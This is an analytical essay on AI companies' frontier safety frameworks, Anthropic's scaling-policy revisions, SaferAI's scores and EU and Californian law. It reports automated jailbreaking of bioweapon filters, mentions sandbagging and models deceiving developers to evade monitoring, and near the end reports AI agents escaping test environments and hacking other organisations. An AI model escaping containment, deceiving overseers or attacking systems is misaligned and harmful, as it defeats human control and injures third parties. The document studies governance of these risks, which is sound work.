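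Campos also objected to the name. He thought "responsible scaling" was misleading for a company that could not rule out a 1 per cent risk of extinction, and he believed that such a risk could not be ruled out for models at Anthropic's third safety level. *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* suggests renaming the policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments" and stating at the top of each one what it is and is not.

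The main defences appeared at about the same time as his post. *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, came out eleven days before it and argued that campaigners for a pause had no coherent policy to offer, whereas if-then commitments were concrete and already available. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Paul Christiano, whom METR credits with much of the idea, argued that even preliminary policies such as Anthropic's reduced risk, because they created urgency about key protections and made a pause more likely if those protections came too slowly. He agreed that they could not replace regulation.

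On 26 October, the day after Campos's post, METR edited its own page to say that it did not intend the policies as a substitute for regulation, then or later. In a footnote, METR attributes the change to unnamed readers who worried that it would seem to endorse the policies as a substitute for regulation or for a global pause. The edit at least partly addressed the complaint about misleading communication, but it did not address the complaint about risk management.

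Much of the disagreement came from what each side compared if-then commitments with. Hubinger and Christiano compared them with what companies and campaigners were otherwise likely to achieve, and by that standard almost any binding promise was progress. Campos compared them with the methods that other dangerous industries already use. Those methods normally start by searching for hazards and deciding how much risk is tolerable, whereas an if-then commitment starts with a capability that someone has already chosen. His objection resembles the charge that frameworks are calculative, but it goes further in one respect, because a policy that lacks the basics of risk management would not be good even as a calculative policy.

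A later review posted under *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies* still called METR's proposal helpful, but concluded that nobody knew how to write a policy that would predictably avoid being far too aggressive or very weak. Anthropic's experience over the next two years supports this conclusion.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter levels for more capable models. According to GovAI, the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic defined the second and third levels in detail but left the fourth and higher levels largely blank, hoping to fill them in once it better understood what such models would be like.

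The early revisions changed details of the commitment. One, on 14 May 2025, concerned theft by insiders. The third level's security standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it covered. The revision excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic describes the change as minor. It may have been a sensible correction of an unrealistic target, but it narrowed the requirement just before Anthropic put the third-level safeguards into effect that same month.

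Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, went much further. It contains no promise to pause regardless of what rivals do. For each threshold, a table lists what Anthropic plans to do whatever other companies do, and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

The two columns sometimes differ greatly. One row covers models that could help an expert team make biological weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt safeguards that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat reliably, which would probably mean the second-highest of the five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. Anthropic itself promises to extend its existing third-level protections to more uses, identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon and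 share policy ideas with governments. The table openly shows this gap, which would have been a reason to stop under the original design.

A clarification in April 2026 added that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, a freedom any company has. The earlier promise to pause mattered because it was supposed to hold even when Anthropic would rather continue.

### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' answer

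One of Anthropic's three reasons for the rewrite was that the thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. An extensive laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Where it was unsure, Anthropic adopted the safeguards as a precaution, but its uncertainty was a poor argument for asking other companies and governments to do the same.

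Anthropic had also hoped that a model reaching a threshold would help persuade governments to act, but it found that they had become more interested in competitiveness and growth. And the higher levels seemed out of reach for a single company. RAND says its top security level is not currently possible and will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept the structure by defining the remaining levels so loosely that it was sure to comply, but it thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

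The argument behind this is that if one developer stops while others continue with weak safeguards, the least careful company sets the pace and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen but says it wants to prepare for it.

The ambiguity is the most persuasive of these reasons because it undermines the main purpose of if-then commitments, which was to let people who disagreed about timing agree on a rule. In biology, the disagreement shifted from when the danger would come to whether it had come. People could see in 2024 that a model might fail an easy test without being proven dangerous, but supporters of if-then commitments seem to have underestimated how long a model could remain in that state.

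The argument about rivals is less convincing as a reason for a change in 2026, since METR had answered it in 2023 with the flexibility clause. Commenters on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* dispute how firm the original promises were. One points out that Karnofsky's 2024 paper discusses escape clauses, and another replies that "we will delay" would be an odd way to write "we will delay unless others don't". METR's clause required a developer to announce that its work was no longer safe. Version 3.0 keeps a milder form of that duty. Anthropic's risk reports must discuss any gap between the company's safeguards and its recommendations for the industry, but the company can go ahead without making an announcement as stark as the one METR required.

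In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the main change was that Anthropic no longer committed to withholding potentially unsafe models if someone else had released one first. He asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't. In a follow-up post, he added that the revision broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. This objection holds even if version 3.0 is the better policy. People who took a job at Anthropic or supported the company because of the promise cannot undo those choices, and they have less reason to believe Anthropic's next promise.

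Campos had warned in 2023 about overselling, and the central promise lasted less than two and a half years. It was the part that would have demanded the most of Anthropic, and it ended before the company had to show whether it would follow through. Christiano had predicted urgency about protections, and Anthropic did build the filters.

### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

Version 3.0 introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, most of them with dates, to replace the pressure that the threat of a pause had created inside the company. Anthropic does not treat the goals as hard commitments, but it grades its own progress against them. Many of the goals need cooperation between departments with other priorities, and Anthropic (2026) explains in the October version that publishing them is meant to force that cooperation.

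One goal Anthropic set in February 2026 concerned jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to answer questions it should refuse. Anthropic pays outsiders who find them through a bug bounty. By 1 January 2027, it aimed to have its own methods find jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the bounty hunters combined. It was only moderately confident that it would succeed.

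According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the company reached the target on 6 October, almost three months early. It built an automated attacker and tested it on the same eight questions that bounty hunters had tried to get answered between April and September, against three generations of filters. Across the 24 combinations of question and filter generation, the automated system beat the best human submission in 23 and matched it in one. It took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

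The result is impressive, although Anthropic set the target, ran the comparison and judged the outcome. Bounty hunters may also be a modest standard. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which discusses the company's August risk report, had noted that Britain's AI Security Institute seemed much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. An attacker that outperformed the institute would be stronger evidence.

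Anthropic moved the date for a study of extremely secure research environments from May to September because it wanted the staff for more basic security work. In October it retired a goal of checking that models follow Claude's Constitution, the document that sets out their intended character and principles. It had met most of that goal, but admitted that it had challenged its own arguments about the models' alignment less extensively than planned. The roadmap names no penalty for missing a goal, but it records every change, so outsiders can see when Anthropic delays or drops one.

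The roadmap's goals have deadlines, whereas an if-then commitment makes work compulsory when a model reaches a threshold. The jailbreak goal gave staff a date by which to improve how they tested their defences, whether or not a model reached a new threshold. On the grounds that speed could itself become a danger, the October roadmap also includes a goal to publish policy proposals on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, or to explain why not. On the safety culture ladder, that is closer to proactive behaviour than waiting for a test result. But dated goals are still a list, and the company can drop an inconvenient one more easily than it could have dropped a promise to pause.

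### Serious but not literal

By August 2026, Mowshowitz had concluded that he should take documents like Anthropic's seriously but not literally. He expected frontier companies in general to rewrite a threshold, or otherwise get around it, if a model technically crossed it in a way that seemed harmless. He also expected them to treat a model as having crossed the threshold if it was technically below the line but obviously dangerous in the way the rule was meant to capture. He thought Anthropic and OpenAI had so far made what seemed like good decisions about which models to release.

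He would still prefer developers to honour a threshold even when they think the case shouldn't count. People hurrying towards a release will find reasons why it doesn't, and a commitment exists to stop them. He accepts that developers must sometimes loosen a rule, since a rule they can never loosen will be weak from the start. But he thinks the bar for doing so should be much higher than it is, especially when a decision is pending, and that companies should sometimes make real sacrifices to keep a rule they have come to think is silly.

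His view is one close reader's forecast, and the public record shows signs of both directions but can't yet confirm both. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel biological weapons in May 2026 to fit the danger better, and Mowshowitz worries that the new wording covers only whether a model can replace scarce human experts. On the cautious side, Anthropic has adopted some safeguards without being sure that a model had crossed the relevant threshold.

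Hudson's account of the ladder partly supports the idea that judgement is a step up. In his account, more advanced organisations scale back some formal systems, and their people act on unease that no procedure covers. A strict rule can also corrupt the measurement it depends on. If declaring a threshold crossed would halt the company, everyone who interprets the tests has a reason to find that it hasn't been crossed. A report that triggers no automatic penalty may be more candid, and Mowshowitz was surprised by how many embarrassing failures Anthropic voluntarily disclosed in August.

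But organisations at the bottom of the ladder rely on judgement too. A manager who ignores a rule because production is behind schedule is using judgement, and so is one who stops work that the rules permit. ExxonMobil used judgement when it gave up the Blackbeard West well, and it did not have to relax a safety rule to do so. In Hudson's description, a proactive organisation keeps its calculative systems and adds to them, so it treats the rules as a minimum and uses judgement to be more careful than they require.

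By that standard, dropping the promise to pause was a step down. Anthropic removed a minimum requirement before the situation it feared had arisen. Acting early on a foreseen problem is normally proactive, but Anthropic did so by loosening a constraint on itself. The roadmap and the risk reports are steps up, if staff keep using them to find problems and then spend money on what they find. The two changes don't cancel out, because they affect different people. Staff now have more realistic goals and a regular occasion to examine the company's risks. Outsiders have to assess Anthropic's reasoning, because the rule whose breach they could have recognised for themselves is gone.

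An independent reviewer could help them do that. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the authority to request an external review of any risk report. It did not request one for the August report, and Mowshowitz thinks it should next time.

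## What twelve published frameworks commit their authors to

In the 2023 dispute, Siméon Campos argued that AI developers should start from the risk management methods of other dangerous industries. He and several co-authors later drew on aviation, nuclear power and banking to set out what such methods would require of an AI company. SaferAI then scored twelve published frameworks against those requirements in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

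The researchers applied 65 criteria to each framework and made 780 judgements in all. A framework scores 0% on a criterion if its text does not mention the matter and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. Firm promises earn more than phrases such as "we may consider". The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight:

- **Risk identification:** how the company finds dangers and works out how they could cause harm.
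- **Risk analysis and evaluation:** how much risk it will accept, and how it measures risk.
- **Risk treatment:** its safeguards, and how it checks that they still work.
- **Risk governance:** who decides, who can object, who audits and what the public learns.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian company that builds models for businesses, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A framework combining the twelve's best provisions on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so most companies could improve a good deal by copying one another. However, on 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score went to a company outside the leading five developers, and the researchers suggest that such companies may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out.

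The totals are a poor guide to whether a framework is calculative or proactive. The criteria most relevant to that distinction cover searching for unknown risks before release, monitoring for new risks after release, and culture. Together they make up less than 9% of the total, so a company could ignore all of them and still score over 90%. The table therefore shows several of them separately.

| Developer | Overall | Unknown risks, before release | New risks, after release | Risk culture | Speak-up culture |
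|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 0% | 5% | 50% | 90% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 0% | 10% | 10% | 25% |
| G42 | 24% | 7% | 25% | 0% | 90% |
| Meta | 21% | 0% | 63% | 0% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 0% | 10% | 25% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 0% | 10% | 10% | 75% |
| Amazon | 18% | 10% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 0% | 5% | 50% | 75% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 7% | 5% | 75% | 10% |
| Magic | 11% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
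| Naver | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 0% | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| Best provisions combined | 54% | 10% | 63% | 75% | 90% |

### Dangers that nobody has named

To score well on unknown risks, a company has to promise a dedicated search for them before it releases a frontier model. The usual method is open-ended red teaming, in which testers probe a model without a fixed list of dangers. They might find a new kind of danger or a new route to a familiar one. For example, a model that can take in much longer texts may handle unfamiliar tasks better, which could change the risk in a field the company already tracks. The company must also state how much time, access and expertise its testers will have and why that is enough. A second criterion is a similar search by outsiders.

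Nine of the twelve frameworks scored 0%, and the other three earned a little credit for related remarks. Amazon writes that its testers are critical in "surfacing early insights into emerging critical capabilities", and NVIDIA says it may test for emerging risks. Neither promises to look for dangers outside its existing categories. Even the combined framework would score only 10% here, because the companies have almost nothing to copy from one another.

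Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in a research paper in 2022, and OpenAI once included the idea in its framework, so the novelty of the field does not explain the gap. In the Beta version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that safety requires "proactive, science-based determinations" of when to proceed. It set up a workstream for adding new categories of risk as they emerged, and conceded that its list was almost certainly incomplete. Version 2, published in April 2025, no longer had the workstream. With this revision, OpenAI also stopped specifically evaluating how persuasive its models are, although recent models had already reached the "medium" risk level, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

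OpenAI added its research categories for dangers, such as sandbagging, that it could not yet measure well. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* presents them as a way to keep pace with emerging capabilities, and they helped the company earn the highest score for covering known risks, 63%. They show that OpenAI is thinking about which dangers it may add to the list next. But the categories cover only dangers that someone has already named, so they can't replace an open-ended search.

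Cohere's framework shows most plainly how the risks a company worries about can depend on what can be measured. It leaves out self-replicating models on the grounds that studies of their likelihood are methodologically immature. That is a reasonable objection to the studies, but it has no bearing on how dangerous such models are.

Meta did much better than the others on new risks after release. It describes periodic workshops in which experts look for new ways its models could cause catastrophe, and it commits to designing tests for what they find, including in entirely new fields. However, Meta does not say how often the workshops will take place, and its process for incorporating new risks starts only when a model could carry out a whole threat scenario, so it may miss a less complete ability that is still harmful. This is still the clearest proactive commitment in the twelve frameworks,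 although Meta scored 0% on both risk culture and speak-up culture.

### Culture in writing

A framework can earn credit for risk culture either by committing to build a strong culture or by including parts of one, such as training and safety drills. NVIDIA scored highest, with 75%. Its framework describes "embedding risk-aware practices into the daily work" of its engineers, researchers and product managers, and interviewing engineering teams to detect early signs of risk. Anthropic received 50%, partly for mandatory information security training.

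If NVIDIA's managers interview engineers about their worries and act on the answers, that is proactive behaviour in Hudson's sense, but the score doesn't measure whether they do. It is based on the framework's text, so a company with an excellent culture would get nothing if its framework were terse, and a company that held no interviews could get 75% for describing them well. The leadership criterion works in much the same way. xAI received 50% on it, partly for stating that it "seriously considers safety and security". xAI ranked second to Anthropic across all the culture criteria, although its 5% for risk treatment was the lowest of the twelve.

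Speak-up culture is a more useful measure, because a company can be held to a promise not to retaliate. Anthropic and G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, scored 90% each. But the channels they describe are mostly for reporting rule-breaking. Anthropic's July 2026 policy still defines them as a way to report possible noncompliance with the policy. An employee worried about something the policy does not mention, like the engineer at Larkfield who noticed the deleted log entries, would have no breach to report. Anthropic partly makes up for this with a separate promise not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly, although going public is a drastic step for someone with only a hunch.

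### Whether the frameworks reach the third rung

Calculative companies quantify their risks, as Shell did with its grid of harm against likelihood. The AI frameworks contain little that is so definite.

SaferAI wanted each company to state a risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, as a combination of severity and probability. One of its examples is a less than 1 per cent chance of more than $500 million in economic damage per year. No company gives such a figure. OpenAI calls harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI sets its threshold for misuse at more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Neither company says how likely such harm would have to be to become unacceptable.

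The thresholds are similarly loose. Amazon's depend on whether a model gives attackers "material uplift". Amazon can measure uplift in trials that compare people with and without the model, but it does not say how large a difference would be material. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for numerical thresholds, so Larkfield, with its gains of 15 and 30 points, would have been unusual. No company states a measurable standard that its safeguards against misuse must meet, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. METR found that the frameworks of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA have no capability thresholds.

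Oddly, two of those three come closest to Shell's grid. Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of harms from low to very high, and NVIDIA multiplies likelihood, severity and observability. Neither company seems to connect these ratings to specific accounts of how a catastrophe could happen.

Many of the promises also leave the company free to decide later. xAI writes that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if it judges the risks unjustifiable. Several companies define danger partly by comparison with rivals. Meta's threshold, for instance, applies only if its model would "uniquely" make a threat scenario possible. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, defends such comparisons, arguing that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage. But when one company lowers its standards, the baseline for the others falls too.

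The frameworks are stronger on procedure. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% for explaining how the company decides whether to go ahead with a model. Amazon describes its security measures over nearly three pages and uses mathematical proofs to check some of its critical software. But few companies describe anyone whose job is to check the decision-makers. Seven scored 0% on internal audit, and only G42 has a dedicated risk committee of managers. Anthropic promises roughly annual reviews by an outside party, but these reviews examine whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the procedures worked.

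By the standards of older industries, most of these documents fall short of a complete calculative system. Some of the gaps are excusable because AI is new. Even the combined framework scores only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, which suggests that nobody yet knows how to do this part well. Inventing a probability would not help, as the mistaken fire rating in the Nimrod safety case showed.

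On governance, the median score is 20%, while the combined framework reaches 75%. This gap is harder to excuse, because banks and nuclear operators have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades, and an AI company can appoint both without any advance in model testing.

These gaps do not move the companies down to the reactive stage, because the frameworks concern catastrophes that have not happened. Most are better described as unfinished calculative documents, with many of the usual parts but few of the measurements and independent checks. Anthropic's and OpenAI's are the most complete, while Naver's and Cohere's barely qualify. The mildest version of the claim, that the document is calculative, is therefore correct about the kind of system most of the authors set out to describe but overstates how much of it they have written down.

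The researchers offer a more sympathetic interpretation. A framework can help a company learn as it goes, and vague or postponed commitments may suit that purpose while the science is young. A framework can also let outsiders hold the company to account, but this requires promises specific enough that outsiders can tell when the company breaks them. The researchers conclude that the current texts serve learning better than accountability.

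### What a low score can and cannot show

SaferAI assessed only the frameworks, not research papers or the reports that companies publish with their models. Anthropic got no credit for its 2022 red teaming because a single paper might describe an experiment that the company had since dropped. A score of 0% on unknown risks means that the company has not promised to search for them, though its staff may be doing so anyway. The scores can also overstate what a company does, since companies do not always keep their promises. xAI, for example, released its Grok 4 model without the documentation it had led people to expect.

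The scores also measure whether a commitment is present, regardless of its quality. A company could score well for defining thresholds even if they were too high to catch anything, or for having an audit even if it hired a weak auditor.

The scoring involves judgement. Two researchers scored the frameworks, two others checked the scores for consistency, and the four published over 100,000 words of reasons so that readers could disagree. Cohere's 50% for finding new kinds of risk after release seems generous, since Meta received the same score for its workshops and Cohere's process is mostly about security flaws. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework, which came third.

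The choice of evidence affects the ranking as well. SaferAI puts Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind. AI Lab Watch, which also considers what companies do, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The Future of Life Institute's index also ranks Google DeepMind higher. None of this casts much doubt on the result for unknown risks, where the scores are so low that a more lenient marker would have found little to reward.

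The twelve companies are also a favourable sample, because they kept their promise to publish a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six others, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that made the same promise in Seoul but had not yet published one.

### Revisions since the assessment

Three of the leading developers have since changed their frameworks or added to them. SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. Under the July version, each risk report must give the criteria Anthropic used to choose which catastrophic risks to assess. This addresses a weakness in version 2.2, which scored only 25% for justifying what it left out. Colleagues who review a draft must also look for gaps in the analysis and could point out a missing danger. But the rules for the reports do not require anyone to test a model for dangers outside the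 list.

Another part of the policy comes closer to such a search. Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical work on AI development and have AI systems examine them for problems, including worrying behaviour by staff or models. The policy gives examples of what to look for but does not limit the search to them, so it could find others. However, the search would cover the company's own activity, not what a new model might enable outsiders to do.

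Google DeepMind (2025) described the third version of its framework as including "systematic risk identification", but SaferAI scored that version 0% on unknown risks. In April 2026 the company added another set of capability levels in certain domains. These give it more points at which to track capabilities, but they are not a search for new dangers.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit Californian and European law, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. OpenAI was working on a rewrite in August, which gives it a chance to restore the workstream for new risks that it dropped in 2025.

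## European and Californian law on safety frameworks

Until 2025, a developer that broke its own safety framework risked criticism but no fine. The European Union and California have since given frameworks legal force, roughly as Holden Karnofsky had hoped. The European rules detail what a framework should contain. California leaves the contents largely to the company but can fine it for not following its framework.

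### The Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale risks arising from those models' most powerful abilities. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) sets out how a developer can do so. The Code is voluntary, and developers may show by other means that they comply with the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Act's rules for these models applied from 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026.

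A company that signs the safety and security chapter must write a framework with measurable risk tiers (the Code's version of capability thresholds) and safeguards for each tier. It must estimate when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached. It may go ahead with a model only if the risk is acceptable with a margin for tests that underrate the model and safeguards that fail. If it can foresee that the risk will soon be unacceptable, it must act before going further. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, gets an unredacted copy of the framework. The company must review the framework every year, or sooner if a serious incident or near miss suggests that the risk is no longer acceptable. The incident or near miss may involve a similar model built by another developer.

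The Code names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. Signatories must also compile their own list of risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. In compiling it, they must consider past incidents and near misses, and examples such as damage to public mental health and the concentration of power. Their model tests must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. SaferAI had found almost nothing of the kind in published frameworks.

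These steps leave a gap because the open-ended testing comes after a signatory has drawn up its list of risks, which it can do from literature reviews and interviews. The testing serves to improve its understanding of a risk already on the list. A company that reads the text literally could therefore look for surprises in how its model carries out cyberattacks and never look for any other kind. Samwald and colleagues ask signatories to interpret the text by its purpose, which should discourage this reading.

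Signatories also promise to promote a healthy risk culture. The Code gives seven examples of indicators:

- Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the framework clearly to staff.
- Staff can speak openly about decisions on systemic risk and challenge them.
- Incentives discourage excessive risk-taking, and the people who assess risk have enough independence to be unbiased.
- Anonymous surveys find that staff feel comfortable raising concerns, know where to take them and understand the framework.
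- Staff actively use internal reporting channels, and the company acts appropriately on what they report.
- The company reminds workers of its whistleblower policy every year and makes the policy easy to find.
- The company does not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that they have reasonable grounds to believe.

Of the seven examples, acting on internal reports comes closest to the weak-signal test. Surveys are a poorer guide, as Hudson warned. Because the seven are only examples, a signatory does not have to satisfy any particular one. METR (2025) wrote a sample framework based on the Code. Its section 6.3, "Promotion of a healthy risk culture", sits between sections on the allocation of resources and readiness for incidents. A company could fill in that section as it would any procedural one.

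The deadlines for reporting serious incidents depend on the harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It must report even if it only reasonably suspects that its model was involved. Signatories do not have to report near misses separately, but they must consider them when identifying risks. They must also keep relevant records before an incident occurs, because the evidence may be lost or overwritten by the time they notice one.

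### Senate Bill 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. Its preamble describes published frameworks as an industry best practice that not all developers follow consistently enough to protect the public. The law's main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations.

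Such a company must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors and the internal use of models. SB 53 does not set a standard for any of these. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the bill simply requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage such risks. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the new version can be weaker. The company may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework. This ban partly addresses Siméon Campos's complaint about overselling.

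SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. SB 53 does not require anyone to look for other ways a model could contribute to such harm.

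Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most categories of incident require that somebody has died or been hurt, or that a catastrophe has occurred. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, provided that the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

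The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. An earlier draft set the maximum at $10 million. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the late amendments, lawmakers also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that result in harm, so near misses no longer count in those categories.

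### Reasons to promise little

Hudson's warning that regulators may keep organisations at the calculative stage applies especially to SB 53, because each company writes the rules that the state enforces. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told *Fortune* that it was "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". If Larkfield were large enough for SB 53 to apply, the Attorney General could check whether it had kept its promise not to release a model without safeguards after a gain of 30 points. If its framework said only that Larkfield would consider appropriate safeguards for models offering meaningful help, a breach would be almost impossible to prove, so a careful lawyer would recommend that wording.

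Under the Code, a lawyer would have more trouble advising a company to promise less, because signatories must keep their frameworks at the state of the art. The Code defines this as going beyond best practice, and best practice as the methods that developers accept as the best available. One company therefore can't promise much less than its peers without falling short. If they all promised less, though, the part of the standard that depends on what developers accept would fall too.

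California's fines are probably too small to explain much of companies' behaviour. For the smallest company under SB 53's main duties, the maximum fine is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue per violation. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its annual sales. A public finding that a company broke its own safety rules might harm it more than either fine.

Companies have been reducing their promises, as this argument predicts. In July 2026 the Californian broadcaster KQED reported that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies, had warned that many developers were quietly retreating from safety commitments. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause about eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. If it had kept the promise in a framework covered by the law and then failed to pause when required, the Attorney General could have sued it. But Anthropic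 gave other reasons for the change, and its worry about careless rivals would have applied without any law. OpenAI removed its workstream for new categories of risk in April 2025, five months before Newsom signed SB 53. The timing doesn't establish that fear of enforcement caused any of these changes.

OpenAI's first framework written for these laws, by contrast, promised more. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Beatrice Nolan and Emily Forlini, 2026) describes this Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026. In it, OpenAI undertook to give each new model a risk tier from one to three for each of the four risks named in the European Code. One of these is loss of control, which the company's older Preparedness Framework does not assess, according to the Midas Project. The Code thus seems to have lengthened OpenAI's list of risks, and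 SB 53 made the longer list enforceable.

Nolan and Forlini found no tiers in the documents OpenAI published with its next three releases, GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under the Preparedness Framework instead. OpenAI may have assigned tiers without publishing them, but SB 53 requires a large developer to summarise the results of its framework's risk assessments when it releases a model. The Midas Project alleges at least three violations of SB 53, and OpenAI replied that it was confident it complied.

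If the allegation is right, OpenAI wrote one document for regulators and used another to make decisions, a failing typical of the calculative stage. The episode also counts in the law's favour, because a small nonprofit could compare a published promise with a published release and spot the difference. SB 53 allows OpenAI to respond either by publishing tiers for its next model or by deleting the promise from its framework, as long as it justifies the change.

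*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, defends letting companies design their own frameworks. Lawmakers may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, but may leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence, with companies choosing and disclosing their methods and public bodies checking their claims. On this view, vague frameworks are tolerable at first if officials learn enough from them to demand more. But the checking is still weak. The report calls on California to strengthen its system for evaluating models, and ten months after the law took effect it still treats the level of detail in frameworks as a choice for the state to make. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, another the Office of Emergency Services, and one adviser OpenAI,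 all of which have a stake in that choice.

### Duties to look further

The main reasons to think law can move companies past the calculative stage are the Code's search for unlisted hazards and the protection of staff who raise concerns. Outsiders can't easily test how well the search works, because signatories give their full frameworks to the AI Office and have to publish only summaries, and only where necessary. OpenAI's four categories provide limited evidence. If they are its full list, the Code has so far led the company to adopt only the risks the Code names.

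SB 53 would give only limited protection to the Larkfield engineer who noticed the missing log entries. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An employee who runs dangerous-capability tests may qualify, but a contractor doing the same work would not. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had weakened safeguards that critics wanted. SB 53 would also protect a report to the authorities only if the engineer had reasonable cause to believe that Larkfield had broken the law or was creating a specific and substantial danger. A few missing log entries are a weak signal because they don't support a belief that strong.

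SB 53 does more for reports made inside the company. A large developer must run an anonymous channel for these employees. To use it, they need only believe in good faith that their information points to such a danger or to a violation. The developer must give anyone who files a report monthly updates on its investigation, and must share the reports with its officers and directors each quarter. The law therefore requires the feedback that calculative organisations usually fail to give. The Attorney General's first annual summary of whistleblower reports is not due until 2027.

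Incident reporting was tested in summer 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and hacked other organisations. At a state hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that OpenAI's case "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The public instead learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators. The Institute for Law & AI considered it "far from clear" whether the breach triggered the reporting laws of California, New York or Illinois. The Code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches fits such an event much better.

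California then began to change course. OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, August 2026). In September Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new AI safety plans, which revived parts of a tougher bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). On Hudson's ladder this is reactive behaviour by the lawmakers and by OpenAI. The legislature had considered and dropped wider definitions of an incident before it passed SB 53.

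### The Commission's inquiries

In October, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the same incidents. The companies had already volunteered documents, but the office found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a report by Euronews. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said the requests dealt with issues such as security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. She did not mention the search for unlisted hazards or the measure on risk culture, but the requests may cover more than she listed.

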